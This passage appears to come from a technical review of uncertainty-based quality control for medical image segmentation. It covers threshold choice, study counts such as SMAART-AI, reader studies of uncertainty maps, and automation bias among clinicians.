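Few segmentation studies report how much harm an error does. The simplest way to set a threshold without that information is to use a percentile, such as flagging the most uncertain 20% of scans, which requires no expert masks. A hospital can calculate the cut-off once from past scans and keep it, or it can review the most uncertain fifth of each week's scans. If a new scanner makes every scan more uncertain, the fixed cut-off sends more scans to the expert, while weekly selection still sends a fifth. If segmentation fails on 40% of the new scans, reviewing 20% can catch at most half of the failures, however good the uncertainty score is.

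Researchers with labelled validation scans usually choose the threshold that optimizes a summary measure, such as Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, used this index for MRI scans of infected spines, defining failure as a Dice score below 0.80. They found the best threshold in each of five cross-validation folds, took the median, which was an average entropy of 0.52, and applied it unchanged to 50 patients from two other hospitals.

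This procedure is sound because the outside patients had no influence on the threshold. Duan and colleagues report that the threshold identified unreliable masks with a sensitivity of 84.3%, and that 89.5% of the accepted masks were reliable. However, no whole number of failures among 50 or fewer patients gives 84.3%, so it is unclear what they counted. They warn that the threshold needs recalibration for any other scanner brand, type of MRI or network.

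Choosing the threshold that maximizes Youden's index also sets how heavily a missed failure is weighted relative to a review. Flagging one more mask raises the index if its probability of failure is higher than the overall failure rate. If 5% of masks fail, the best threshold therefore weights a missed failure 20 times as heavily as a review. If 50% fail, the ratio drops to 2, although a hospital has no reason to care less about each failure when failures are more common.

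Another popular measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × failures caught / (masks flagged + all failures)

Flagging one more mask with failure probability *η* adds an average of 2*η* to the numerator of this fraction and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if *η* is greater than half the current F1. A rule with an F1 of 0.60 should therefore stop flagging when the probability of failure drops below 30%. That threshold is right if a missed failure costs a little over three times as much as a review, a ratio that seems too low for most medical uses.

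A conformal threshold, described earlier, limits unflagged failures instead of balancing them against false alarms. The hospital still has to decide how much extra review a lower limit is worth.

### SMAART-AI: ten networks and four cancer groups

Ahmed and colleagues published enough counts for their muscle-measurement system, SMAART-AI, that its thresholds can be compared with random flagging. The system finds the third lumbar vertebra on a CT scan, picks a slice, outlines the muscle and reports its area. Ten nnU-Net models, five from each of two network designs, produce the segmentation. Ahmed and colleagues trained them on only 60 slices, 45 from people with gastroesophageal cancer and 15 from people with pancreatic tumours or cysts.

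The researchers compared the system's area measurements with manual ones for 25 gastroesophageal, 53 colorectal, 109 pancreatic and 154 ovarian images, and counted an error above 2.5% as high. They put the variation between experts at 0.5% to 1%, so the limit is reasonable for the task. But the system's median error across the last three groups was 2.48%, so probably just under half of those images count as failures.

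The table shows the Pearson correlation between several uncertainty scores and the error in muscle area. The first column of numbers comes from Monte Carlo dropout, which the team tried only on the gastroesophageal images, and the other columns come from the ten-model ensemble.

| Score | Gastroesophageal, dropout | Gastroesophageal | Colorectal | Pancreatic | Ovarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV of muscle area | 0.296 | 0.910 | 0.759 | 0.522 | 0.660 |
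| CV per pixel, averaged | 0.739 | 0.852 | 0.529 | 0.526 | 0.756 |
| Variance, whole image | 0.720 | 0.866 | 0.571 | 0.546 | 0.755 |
| Variance, muscle only | 0.664 | 0.723 | 0.647 | 0.523 | 0.798 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.474 | 0.516 | 0.749 |
| Expected entropy | 0.869 | 0.701 | −0.442 | −0.316 | 0.655 |

The two negative values for expected entropy are probably a copying mistake. They are identical to the values the study gives for the average calibrated probability, which should correlate negatively with error.

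The CV of muscle area had the highest correlation of any score for the gastroesophageal ensemble, but with dropout its correlation was only 0.296, which was not statistically significant. This may be because the team averaged the predictions of five networks in each of the 20 dropout runs before measuring the area, which removed the disagreement between networks. Small random changes at the muscle's border also tend to cancel when the pixels are added up. Eaton-Rosen and colleagues' dropout runs similarly gave nearly the same tumour volume every time. The variance of individual pixels doesn't cancel in this way, and with dropout its correlation was 0.720.

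Ahmed and colleagues then set thresholds for two of the ensemble's scores, separately for each cancer group. They describe choosing a threshold either by taking a percentile of the group's scores or by comparing candidate thresholds on labelled images. The next table gives results calculated from their counts. The CV thresholds are presumably percentages.

| Group | Threshold | Images flagged | High errors caught | Caught by random flags | High errors among accepted images |
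|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gastroesophageal | CV 2.00 | 5 of 25 (20%) | 4 of 5 | 1.0 | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Gastroesophageal | Variance 0.50 | 7 of 25 (28%) | 4 of 5 | 1.4 | 1 of 18 (6%) |
| Colorectal | Variance 0.12 | 36 of 53 (68%) | 22 of 31 | 21.1 | 9 of 17 (53%) |
| Colorectal | Variance 0.20 | 18 of 53 (34%) | 12 of 31 | 10.5 | 19 of 35 (54%) |
| Colorectal | CV 0.30 | 36 of 53 (68%) | 23 of 31 | 21.1 | 8 of 17 (47%) |
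| Colorectal | CV 0.50 | 23 of 53 (43%) | 14 of 31 | 13.5 | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| Pancreatic | Variance 0.20 | 53 of 109 (49%) | 23 of 35 | 17.0 | 12 of 56 (21%) |
| Pancreatic | Variance 0.40 | 16 of 109 (15%) | 9 of 36 | 5.3 | 27 of 93 (29%) |
| Pancreatic | CV 0.60 | 54 of 109 (50%) | 22 of 35 | 17.3 | 13 of 55 (24%) |
| Pancreatic | CV 1.00 | 32 of 109 (29%) | 15 of 35 | 10.3 | 20 of 77 (26%) |
| Ovarian | Variance 0.35 | 102 of 154 (66%) | 90 of 113 | 74.8 | 23 of 52 (44%) |
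| Ovarian | Variance 0.60 | 56 of 154 (36%) | 52 of 114 | 41.5 | 62 of 98 (63%) |
| Ovarian | CV 1.00 | 109 of 154 (71%) | 92 of 112 | 79.3 | 20 of 45 (44%) |
| Ovarian | CV 1.50 | 71 of 154 (46%) | 64 of 112 | 51.6 | 48 of 83 (58%) |

The number of high errors in a group should not depend on the threshold, but it varies between 35 and 36 for the pancreatic images and between 112 and 114 for the ovarian ones. The study's reported specificities for the ovarian group also imply one fewer image than the counts in its text. These discrepancies are too small to affect any conclusion here.

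The gastroesophageal result looks excellent, but it is based on five high errors in 25 images from ten patients, and most of the training images came from the same cancer group.

In the colorectal group, the flags were hardly better than chance. With a variance threshold of 0.12, an expert would review 68% of the images to find 71% of the high errors. Random flagging would do at least as well about 39% of the time. The CV of muscle area did no better, although its correlation with the error was 0.759, which Ahmed and colleagues class as very strong. A few large errors could account for the high correlation, as in the earlier made-up example of 100 scans. In one of the colorectal images they show, the system measured 79.7 cm² of muscle and the manual figure was 63.5 cm², an error of 25%. In *Deep neural network ensemble for on-the-fly quality control*, Hann, Popescu and colleagues (2021) also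 point out a potential flaw in judging a quality score by its Pearson correlation.

Some of the colorectal errors may come from the choice of slice rather than the outline. SMAART-AI measured 36 of the 53 areas to within 2.5% of the manual figure when an expert picked the slice, but only 22 when it picked the slice itself. The threshold counts also include 22 low errors, so they appear to come from the automatic slices. If so, at least 14 of the 31 high errors would have been low on the expert's slice. Ten networks can all produce the same correct outline of the wrong slice, so the uncertainty of the mask can't reveal this mistake. The pancreatic and ovarian counts are consistent with expert-picked slices, which may be one reason the flags worked better there.

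For the pancreatic images, a variance threshold of 0.20 caught 23 high errors, compared with 17 expected from random flagging. Random flagging would do this well only about once in 80 tries. For the ovarian images, a threshold of 0.35 caught 90 high errors, compared with 75 expected from random flagging, and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

At the higher threshold of 0.60, the rule flagged only 56 ovarian images, and 52 of them had high errors. Those 52 were only 46% of all the images with high errors, but a perfect score flagging the same number of images would have caught just four more. When three quarters of the images fail, catching most of the failures means reviewing a large share of the images.

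SMAART-AI also overestimated muscle area in the ovarian group by 12 cm² on average, or about 11%. Flagging doesn't address this common cause of the ovarian failures, because an error that all ten networks make in the same direction doesn't increase their disagreement. Retraining on some ovarian scans would probably help more than any threshold.

### What the counts imply under Chow's rule

The two variance thresholds divide each of the larger groups into three bands. The share of high errors in each band estimates the probability needed to apply Chow's rule.

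| Group | Above the higher threshold | Between the thresholds | Below the lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal | 12 of 18 (67%) | 10 of 18 (56%) | 9 of 17 (53%) |
| Pancreatic | 9 of 16 (56%) | 14 of 37 (38%) | 12 of 56 (21%) |
| Ovarian | 52 of 56 (93%) | 38 of 46 (83%) | 23 of 52 (44%) |

A hospital should accept the least uncertain pancreatic images without review only if avoiding one error above 2.5% is worth fewer than about five expert reviews. The figure is just over two reviews for the least uncertain ovarian images and just under two for the colorectal ones. If avoiding such an error is worth much more than these figures, an expert should measure every image in all three groups. If it is worth less, the hospital should choose a more lenient error limit, which would also leave fewer failures to find.

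With the lower variance threshold in each of these groups, the system flags 191 of the 316 images (60%) and catches 135 of the 179 high errors (75%), while random flags would catch 113. At four minutes per image, an expert would need almost 13 hours to review the flagged images and 21 hours to review all of them. Reviewing only the flagged images would save eight hours but leave 44 of the 125 accepted measurements (35%) off by more than 2.5%.

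One group's threshold may not suit another. In the study, a CV threshold of 1.00 flags 29% of the pancreatic images but 71% of the ovarian ones. A variance threshold of 0.20 catches 66% of the high errors in the pancreatic group and 39% in the colorectal group. It is therefore sensible to set thresholds separately for each group, but the hospital then needs labelled images from each group to measure how well a threshold works. The reported counts cover every image with a manual measurement. If Ahmed and colleagues used the same images to choose the thresholds, the results on new patients would probably be somewhat worse.

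### How much review other studies needed

Flagging worked much better in *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation*, where most outlines were good to begin with. The team used 30% of the outlines in each of three collections to find the entropy threshold with the best F1 score, then tested it on the other 70%. For failures defined by the Dice score, entropy had a sensitivity of 91.7% and a precision of 44.2%, while variance and mutual information both had a sensitivity of 83% and a precision of about 35%. For failures defined by surface distance, the difference in sensitivity was larger, with 88.9% for entropy and 55.6% for the other two.

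In the team's example of 100 scans, an expert would review about 35, of which 15 would be failures and 20 false alarms. One or two failures would go unflagged among the other 65, a rate of about 2%. These flags are worthwhile if a missed failure is between about 2 and 50 times as bad as a review. But the precision and sensitivity correspond to an F1 score of 0.60, which implies that the threshold was tuned as if a missed failure were only about three times as bad as a review. A hospital that considers missed failures more serious than that should lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

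The evidence also comes from a small sample. The three collections contain 59 patients, or 118 hippocampi, so the test covered about 83 outlines and probably no more than 14 failures. The epilepsy collection has only eight patients, so its threshold came from about five outlines, perhaps one of them a failure.

For heart scans, *Estimating Uncertainty in Neural Networks for Cardiac MRI Segmentation* (2020) compares several Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods. To reduce the share of poor segmentations to 5%, an expert would have to review the most uncertain 31% to 48% of images, depending on the method, compared with 75% to 78% if the images were chosen at random. Random review removes failures in proportion to the images it covers, so these figures imply that 20% to 23% of the segmentations were poor at first and that flagging caught about three quarters of them.

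The table compares these results with those of SMAART-AI at its lower variance thresholds. The last column gives the range of *r* / *L*, the cost of a review divided by the cost of a missed failure, in which reviewing only the flagged segmentations costs less than reviewing all or none of them.

| Task | Failed | Flagged | Failures caught | Failures among accepted | Range of *r* / *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
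| Hippocampus, MRI | About 17% | Up to 35% | 92% | About 2% | 2%–44% |
| Heart, MRI | 20%–23% | 31%–48% | 75%–78% | 7%–10% | At least 10%–31% |
| Muscle, pancreatic group | 32% | 49% | 66% | 21% | 21%–43% |
| Muscle, ovarian group | 73% | 66% | 80% | 44% | 44%–88% |
| Muscle, colorectal group | 58% | 68% | 71% | 53% | 53%–61% |

The table can't show which uncertainty score is best because the definitions of failure differ. But it shows that sensitivity alone is a poor guide to whether a rule is worth using. The colorectal and pancreatic rules catch similar shares of the high errors, yet the colorectal rule is worth using only in a very narrow range of costs.

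Flagging can also be pointless when too few segmentations fail. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal (2026), in *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation*, simulated MRI scans of 60 people, most of them with brain tumours, and ranked slices by their average entropy over 30 dropout runs. The average Dice score was 0.990 without review. Sending the most uncertain 10%, 25% or 40% of slices to an expert raised the average for the rest to 0.991, 0.994 or 0.996, respectively. They recommend 25% as a practical setting.

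None of the 120 undamaged slices in this test had a Dice score below 0.65, the cutoff for failure, and the worst scored 0.887. The expert would have reviewed a quarter of the slices without finding any failures. With no failures in 120 slices, the true failure rate is probably below 2.5%, so reviewing a typical slice makes sense only if a failure costs at least 40 times as much as a review. The small rise in the average Dice score of the accepted slices is weak evidence that review was useful, because removing the lowest scores from any list raises its average.

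Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal also damaged the simulated images to produce failures. Entropy detected failures well after a strong change in contrast (AUROC 0.99) and fairly well after added noise (0.84). For motion, blur, low resolution and missing patches, the AUROC was between 0.11 and 0.29, so failed slices tended to have lower entropy than good ones. They note that the milder kinds of damage caused too few failures for a reliable result. If the pattern is real, a hospital that reviewed the most uncertain quarter of such images would catch fewer failures than if it reviewed a random quarter.

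### The time a flag takes

Duan and colleagues timed nine physicians as they reviewed masks with and without uncertainty maps, but did not compare reviewing only flagged cases with reviewing every case. The hippocampus team points out that how much time flagging saves depends on how long it takes to review and correct a flagged outline compared with drawing one by hand.

Suppose checking a hippocampus takes two minutes and correcting a failed outline takes another ten. In the example of 100 scans, checking the 35 flagged cases and correcting the 15 failures among them would take 35 × 2 + 15 × 10 = 220 minutes. Full review would take 200 minutes for the checks and about 160 for the corrections, or about 360 in total. Flagging cuts the number of reviews by 65% but the expert's time by only about 40%, because most of the failures are still caught and corrected. The 20 false alarms take 40 minutes.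 Low precision is therefore less of a burden when a good outline is quick to recognise than when every flag means drawing a new outline from scratch.

Computing the uncertainty score usually takes few resources compared with expert review. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal needed about 0.4 seconds for 30 runs on one small slice, without a graphics processor. The hippocampus team estimated that processing 30 patients with its three chosen programs released 0.85 kg of carbon dioxide, compared with 4.65 kg for five programs, which together were no more accurate.

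### Errors caught with a fixed amount of review

Maganti and Gowda propose comparing uncertainty methods by the share of errors they catch within a fixed review budget. Their main experiments rank individual pixels and set the budget at 20% of each image's pixels. The table shows what dropout and test-time augmentation caught with a U-Net on each of four collections. It also shows the effect of training a small extra model on validation images to predict the probability that each pixel is wrong, which Chow's rule requires.

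| Images | Dropout | Augmentation | Dropout, extra model | Augmentation, extra model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina (DRIVE) | 62.3% | 81.7% | 79.6% | 83.0% |
| Retina (FIVES) | 79.0% | 92.8% | 86.1% | 92.4% |
| Skin lesions | 77.2% | 93.2% | 90.1% | 93.6% |
| Polyps | 58.0% | 92.5% | 86.8% | 93.9% |

Augmentation caught more errors than dropout in all four collections. Adding the extra model improved dropout's results a great deal but augmentation's very little, and it slightly worsened augmentation's result on one retinal collection. For DRIVE, the extra model was trained on only four images, so the DRIVE result may not hold for other eyes.

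Augmentation's advantage over dropout depends partly on the number of runs. With two, four or six runs each, augmentation had the higher AUROC in all 24 comparisons, by 0.035 on average. On FIVES, however, 50 dropout runs had a higher AUROC than six augmented copies (0.878 against 0.858, using variance). Ensembles beat augmentation on some collections but lost to it on DRIVE.

The choice of method can also depend on whether researchers look at AUROC or at errors caught. Maganti and Gowda compared augmentation with the network's plain probability on nine combinations of collection and network. In four of them, one method had the higher AUROC but the other caught more errors with a review budget of 20%.

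Suppose, for example, that 10 of 100 pixels are wrong and the expert can check 20. Score A ranks seven wrong pixels first and the other three last, while score B ranks all ten in places 16 to 25.

| | AUROC | Caught with 20 checks | Caught with 25 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.70 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Score B | 0.83 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Score B has the higher AUROC because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds. An expert with time for 20 checks would still do better with score A, but with time for 25, score B would be the better choice. A hospital should therefore compare scores at the number of checks its experts have time to do.

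A team should also compare uncertainty methods on the units its experts review, since nobody checks scattered single pixels. When Maganti and Gowda divided the polyp images into fixed blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, dropout caught 46% of the errors with a budget of 20%. When they instead selected the patches of 16 pixels that dropout rated most uncertain, it caught 80%. On DRIVE, changing the unit reversed the ranking of dropout and augmentation in 63% of the settings they tried. That figure comes from 20 test images and an arbitrary set of settings, so it shows that reversals are common but isn't a general rate.

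All of these figures are based on the assumption that the expert corrects every wrong pixel, but some pixels may have no agreed correction. Two people outlined the vessels in the DRIVE images and disagreed on 5.3% of the pixels, nearly all within two pixels of a vessel's edge. Uncertainty predicted where they would disagree, with an AUROC of about 0.81. But among the disputed pixels, it could not be used to identify which ones the network had labelled wrongly according to the reference. Experts who review the most uncertain pixels will therefore spend some of their time on borders where a second expert might reverse the first one's correction.

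Maganti and Gowda also tested the extra model on a different collection or network from the one it was trained on, in 18 pairings. It did significantly worse than a model trained on the new images in nine pairings and better in four. Compared with ranking by the uncertainty score alone, it did better in eight and worse in seven. A hospital without labelled scans would gain little on average from using another hospital's review model. It could start by ranking masks by the uncertainty score and having its experts review as many of the most uncertain ones as they can manage. The hospital can then use their corrections to measure how often flagged masks fail. Chow's rule also requires the failure rate among accepted masks, so the experts would have to check a random sample of those as well.

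## Whether flags and uncertainty maps help reviewers

A flag is useful only if the reviewer then corrects the mask, but most studies of flagging do not include real reviewers. Ruckli and colleagues simulated the corrections, and Maganti and Gowda assumed that the expert fixes every wrong pixel. Sahlsten and colleagues proposed that a medical expert inspect and correct each flagged tumour outline, but did not test that step. Real reviewers may overlook an error, correct only part of it, or change something that was right. A few recent studies, nearly all in radiotherapy, have observed reviewers at work.

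### The Lund prostate study

In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025) showed uncertainty maps to radiation oncologists at Skåne University Hospital in Lund, Sweden. They trained nnU-Net on MRI scans of 434 prostate cancer patients, with one model for the prostate target (the volume to irradiate) and another for the rectum. Ten-fold cross-validation produced ten networks for each. At every voxel, the software calculated the standard deviation of the ten networks' probabilities, which is 0 if the networks agree and about 0.5 if half give 0 and half give 1. It displayed the result as a blue-to-red colour map that the oncologists could blend with the scan.

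Four oncologists with 7 to 18 years of experience edited the outlines of 35 other patients without the map. At least four weeks later, each started again from the same unedited outlines with the map.

| Oncologist | Median time without the map | Time saved with the map | Confidence in the final prostate outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7 min (own estimate) | None (own estimate) | No clear change |
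| C | 4.5 min | 0.7 min (15%) | No clear change |
| D | 7.0 min | 1.0 min (14%) | Lower |
| E | 6.0 min | 2.0 min (33%) | Slightly higher |

All three oncologists who recorded their times were faster with the map. Three of the four oncologists found the map helpful. The fourth, oncologist D, did not, although D's ratings changed the most.

All four oncologists changed fewer voxels of the prostate target when they had the uncertainty map. The number of edited voxels fell by 50% where the standard deviation was below 0.1. There was no clear trend for the rectum. The oncologists' behaviour changed most where the networks agreed, although Rogowski and colleagues had expected the map to direct attention to the uncertain regions. They interpret this as greater trust in the model.

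In the most extreme prostate case, oncologist B first corrected the model's outline substantially without the uncertainty map (a Dice score of 0.91 against the model's outline), then barely changed it with the map (0.98). Either the first correction was unnecessary or the second outline kept an error. The study can't show which, because it measured all edits against the model's own output and had no independent reference.

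Many of the omitted edits may have been unnecessary. Van Aalst (2024), in *Reliability of Uncertainty for Assessing the generalisability of Deep Learning Segmentation*, reports that reviewers of head and neck outlines make many corrections of less than 2 mm, often with minimal effect on the dose. For the Lund patients, the public dataset *LUND-PROBE* includes every oncologist's edited outlines from both rounds. A panel that didn't know which round an outline came from could settle the question for these patients by judging the places where the two versions differ.

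The initial outlines were also very good. Outlines edited without the map had median Dice scores between 0.97 and 0.99 when compared with the model's originals. With so few serious errors to find, the study provides little evidence on whether a map helps reviewers catch a failure. The networks were trained on outlines drawn at the same hospital, and Rogowski and colleagues warn that relying on the map could lead to overconfidence where the training data don't match local practice.

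### Time saved by repetition

All the Lund oncologists used the uncertainty map in the second round, after they had edited the same 35 patients in the first. They may have been faster because the task was familiar.

Maruccio, Simões and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Impact of uncertainty maps on manual editing of rectal cancer segmentation*. They asked six clinicians to edit outlines of the treatment target for ten rectal cancer patients in two sessions, two months apart. In each session, the clinicians had uncertainty maps for only five of the ten patients. The team simulated the outlines and maps using earlier outlines of each patient by five experts. They presented one expert's outline as the model's and the disagreement between the experts as its uncertainty.

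In the conference abstract in ESTRO's *Abstract Book PART II* (2026), the median time was 4.2 minutes with an uncertainty map and 4.1 without. Between the first and second sessions, however, the median time fell by 45%, from 6.2 to 3.4 minutes, and the amount of editing fell by 63%. Both reductions are larger than those in Lund, so repetition alone could explain the Lund results.

That doesn't prove that the maps had no effect in Lund. The Lund oncologists had edited segmentations for 35 patients before the second round began, so they may have done most of their learning by then. Their edits also decreased most where uncertainty was lowest, which repetition wouldn't obviously cause. The Dutch study had only about 60 edits with maps and 60 without, and the times varied so much that it could easily have missed a 14% saving. Still, its design is better for measuring time, and it weakens the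 statement in *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* that displaying uncertainty can save time during manual correction.

In interviews, the clinicians said that workload, mood and memory influenced their editing more than the maps did. They had little trust in the maps and used them mainly to confirm decisions they had already made. They thought maps might be more useful for poor outlines, which neither study tested.

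### Automation bias

Human-factors researchers first described automation bias, or overreliance on a computer's output, in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement of the size of this bias in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

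| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A person editing an outline can accept part of a suggestion, unlike a person choosing a category. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, measured how much of an error remains after editing. They studied bladder cancer treatments in Essen, Germany, where the treatment team adapts the plan to a new scan at each session. Software carries the target outline over from an earlier scan, and a physician corrects it.

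The researchers found 13 places where two algorithms put the outline more than 5 mm apart and a nearby landmark, such as bone, showed the correct position. Thirteen physicians then corrected the outlines from both algorithms and from a third method that copied the old outline. They worked in random order and did not know which method had produced each outline.

On average, about 70% of the original error remained after correction, so an outline that started 10 mm off would end up about 7 mm off. The best physician left 43% of the error, and the least effective left essentially all. In 151 of 169 comparisons (89%), the algorithm that was worse before correction was still worse afterwards. The physicians tended to make larger changes to the worse outlines, but the changes were too small.

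If a flagging rule catches 80% of failures and reviewers remove 30% of the error in each, review removes only 24% of the total error in the failed masks. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for obvious failures, since a missing kidney is easier to notice than a bladder outline that is 7 mm off. The Essen team also chose difficult stretches of a target whose edge doesn't always follow visible anatomy. But for errors of this kind, the usual assumption of perfect correction greatly overstates the benefit of review.

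In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025) compared editing AI-generated outlines with drawing them from scratch. Two oncologists outlined the prostate on CT by hand and later edited outlines from Limbus Contour, the commercial program that Hoque and colleagues tested. A panel of three experts drew the reference outlines.

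| Prostate outline | Dice score with the reference, first oncologist | Dice score with the reference, second oncologist |
|---|---|---|
| Program's outline, unedited | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Program's outline, edited | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Drawn by hand | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Both oncologists improved the program's outlines by editing them, but the outlines they drew manually were more accurate. Their agreement with each other was nevertheless higher for the edited outlines, with a Dice score of 0.89 compared with 0.78 for the manual ones. A department that judged the program by how well its doctors agreed would have wrongly concluded that the program made them more accurate.

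Arjmandi and colleagues also suggest that the oncologists may have seen the remaining differences and decided that the outline was good enough, which would be reasonable under time pressure. Interviews after each case could help distinguish this from bias.

These results suggest that an expert should sometimes delete a badly wrong mask and start again. That takes much longer, so it makes sense only for the small share of masks with a high probability of failure.

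### When the map shows low uncertainty

*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* lists showing users the uncertainty in an AI system's output as a possible way to prevent automation bias. This could work where the map shows high uncertainty. But where all the networks make the same mistake, the map is blue, indicating low uncertainty, and a reviewer who trusts it has less reason to look there. The halved edits in Lund are consistent with this, but also with the map saving the oncologists from pointless edits.

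Whether a map helps overall therefore depends on what share of the errors lies in the regions it marks as uncertain. Under the made-up rates used earlier for flags, reviewers would catch 70% of errors without a map. With one, they would catch 95% of errors in uncertain regions and 35% of the rest, so the map would help only if more than about 58% of all errors lay in uncertain regions. No reader study has measured the real rates.

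One Lund participant worried that inexperienced oncologists might hesitate to edit outside the coloured region. The mammography and Essen results support this concern. In Essen, physicians with less than two years of contouring experience left 12 to 13 percentage points more of the error uncorrected than their colleagues did. In *BAT-RM* (2026), by contrast, junior doctors reviewing automatic outlines for cervical cancer edited an average of 1.7 slices per case, compared with 0.4 for experts. But more edits don't necessarily correct more errors, and the study didn't display uncertainty, so it can't show whether a map would have discouraged the junior doctors from editing.

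A department could look for automation bias in its own records. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, suggests tracking the Dice score and the time radiologists spend on adjustments. If the same model's score rises while adjustment time falls, its users may be relying on it too much. Both changes occurred for the prostate in the second Lund round. The Dutch clinicians also edited less and worked faster in their second session, with or without maps, so familiarity can produce the same pattern. The pattern is a reason to check the outlines independently, but it doesn't prove bias.

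### What clinicians want to see

In *Quantifying and visualising uncertainty in deep learning-based segmentation for radiation therapy* (2024), Huet-Dastarac, van Acht and colleagues asked 16 radiation oncologists and radiation therapists in the Netherlands and Belgium to rate ten ways of displaying uncertainty. Most had used automatic segmentation for years but were unfamiliar with uncertainty estimates. The table shows the average overall scores for seven of the displays, on a scale from 0 to 5.

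| Display | Score |
|---|---|
| Outline coloured green where the model is confident and red where it isn't | 3.87 |
| One green or red light for the whole structure | 3.23 |
| Outline coloured on a continuous scale | 3.20 |
| Continuous map of the outline and its surroundings | 3.11 |
| Green or red light for each slice, with dose lines | 1.79 |
| Percentage for each slice | 1.77 |
| Percentage for the whole structure | 1.73 |

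Many participants disliked percentages because two colleagues could interpret the same number differently. They wanted an agreed threshold, which turns the number back into a yes-or-no flag. Discussions at several of the hospitals led to a two-level display, in which the reviewer first sees a light for the whole structure, then sees the coloured outline only if the light is red. Some participants also suggested keeping the light green if an uncertain part of the outline has no effect on the dose.

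The two-level display fits the evidence on scores fairly well, because pairwise Dice can set the light and a voxel map can colour the outline. But participants expected a green light to save the most time because they could skip the structure, so reviewers would probably miss a failed segmentation marked green.

Participants gave opinions about pictures, and nobody used the displays on real patients. Some participants discussed their scores with each other. The Lund map was continuous, the type that scored lower, so a simpler display might have given different results there.

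Two other studies from 2024 were more favourable to continuous maps. In *Clinical assessment of deep learning-based uncertainty maps in lung cancer segmentation*, Maruccio, Eppinga and colleagues showed two clinicians uncertainty maps of lung tumours. According to Huet-Dastarac and colleagues, the clinicians' perceived uncertainty correlated with two of the calculated measures. This suggests that people can read such maps, but not that they edit better with them. In *Probability maps for deep learning based head and neck tumor segmentation*, De Biase, Ziegfeld and colleagues replaced the single outline with a map of tumour probability that users could adjust. Rogowski and colleagues report that users found the map intuitive and time-saving and preferred it to a single outline.

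A tool that people like in a demonstration may still be awkward to use. For *Implementation of delineation error detection systems in time-critical radiotherapy* (2024), Chaves-de-Plaza, Mody and colleagues built software that sorts each organ's slices by priority, based on uncertainty, radiation dose and known error. An oncologist and a radiotherapy technologist at a Dutch proton therapy centre tried it. Both found it tiring, and the oncologist objected that "jumping between slices is not logical" because it disrupted their sense of the organ's 3D shape. The technologist partly went back to reading the slices in order.

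The researchers then simulated the review of six structures in 42 patients. They assumed a perfect error detector, so the simulated clinician checked only slices with real errors.

| Order of review | Slices visited | Errors reached | Time | Time with 4 extra seconds per slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All slices in order | 140 | 100% | 17.3 min | – |
| Only slices with errors, worst first | 98 | 100% | 14.3 min | 20.6 min |
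| Only slices with a high dose, highest first | 96 | 68% | 11.0 min | 17.2 min |

Even perfect flags cut review time by only 17%. If jumping between slices added four seconds per slice, for instance because clinicians had to reorient themselves, review took 19% longer than reading everything. This is a good reason to flag whole structures instead of single slices, since a reviewer can then read each flagged structure from end to end.

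*Uncertainty-Guided Handshake* (2026) criticises most systems for showing uncertainty only as a passive overlay. Its system for brain tumours sends the clinician only the parts of the tumour where the segmentation fails severely, each with a proposed boundary to refine. This may be quicker than interpreting a heat map, but the Essen results are a reason to check whether clinicians correct the proposed boundary far enough.

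### Stages of validation

Researchers usually test a new score on old scans before anyone relies on it. The table lists five stages of validation, with examples of studies that reached the first three.

| Stage | What it can show | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Whether the score finds bad masks among old scans | Rimez and colleagues; Ruckli and colleagues |
| External test | Whether it still does so on scans from elsewhere | Sahlsten and colleagues; Hémon and colleagues; Duan and colleagues |
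| Reader study | How people respond to a flag or map | Rogowski and colleagues; Maruccio and colleagues; Chaves-de-Plaza and colleagues; Duan and colleagues |
| Silent running | How the rule performs on current patients while nobody sees its flags | Apparently none |
| Prospective use | Time, accuracy and harm when experts act on the flags | Apparently none |

Many papers stop at the first stage but describe a benefit that only a reader study could show. For example, Zabihollahy, Viswanathan and colleagues (2022) tested their outlines on 30 MRI scans from 13 patients in *Fully automated segmentation of clinical target volume in cervical cancer*. They added an uncertainty map from 100 dropout runs to draw physicians' attention to regions that may need correction, and assumed that it would help.

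The reader studies in the table tested maps or the order of slices, but none tested a rule that sends some cases to an expert and lets the others through. No prospective or randomised trial of such a rule seems to have appeared by December 2026. Maruccio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that uncertainty maps are not part of current clinical workflows.

Running the software silently would be an easy next step for radiotherapy departments, where doctors already review every outline. The software would record which cases it would have flagged, and the department would compare that list with the doctors' corrections. This would show how many flags to expect in a normal week and whether the number jumps after a change of scanner. However, the corrections are an imperfect standard because doctors may leave some errors uncorrected.

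### A trial of a flagging rule

A trial could randomly assign patients to one of three kinds of review: doctors check every outline with no flags shown, check every outline with flags shown, or check only the flagged outlines. Each doctor would see each patient once, which would avoid the repetition problem in Lund. In the third group, a second doctor would check the unflagged outlines after the first doctor had finished but before treatment began, to keep patients safe.

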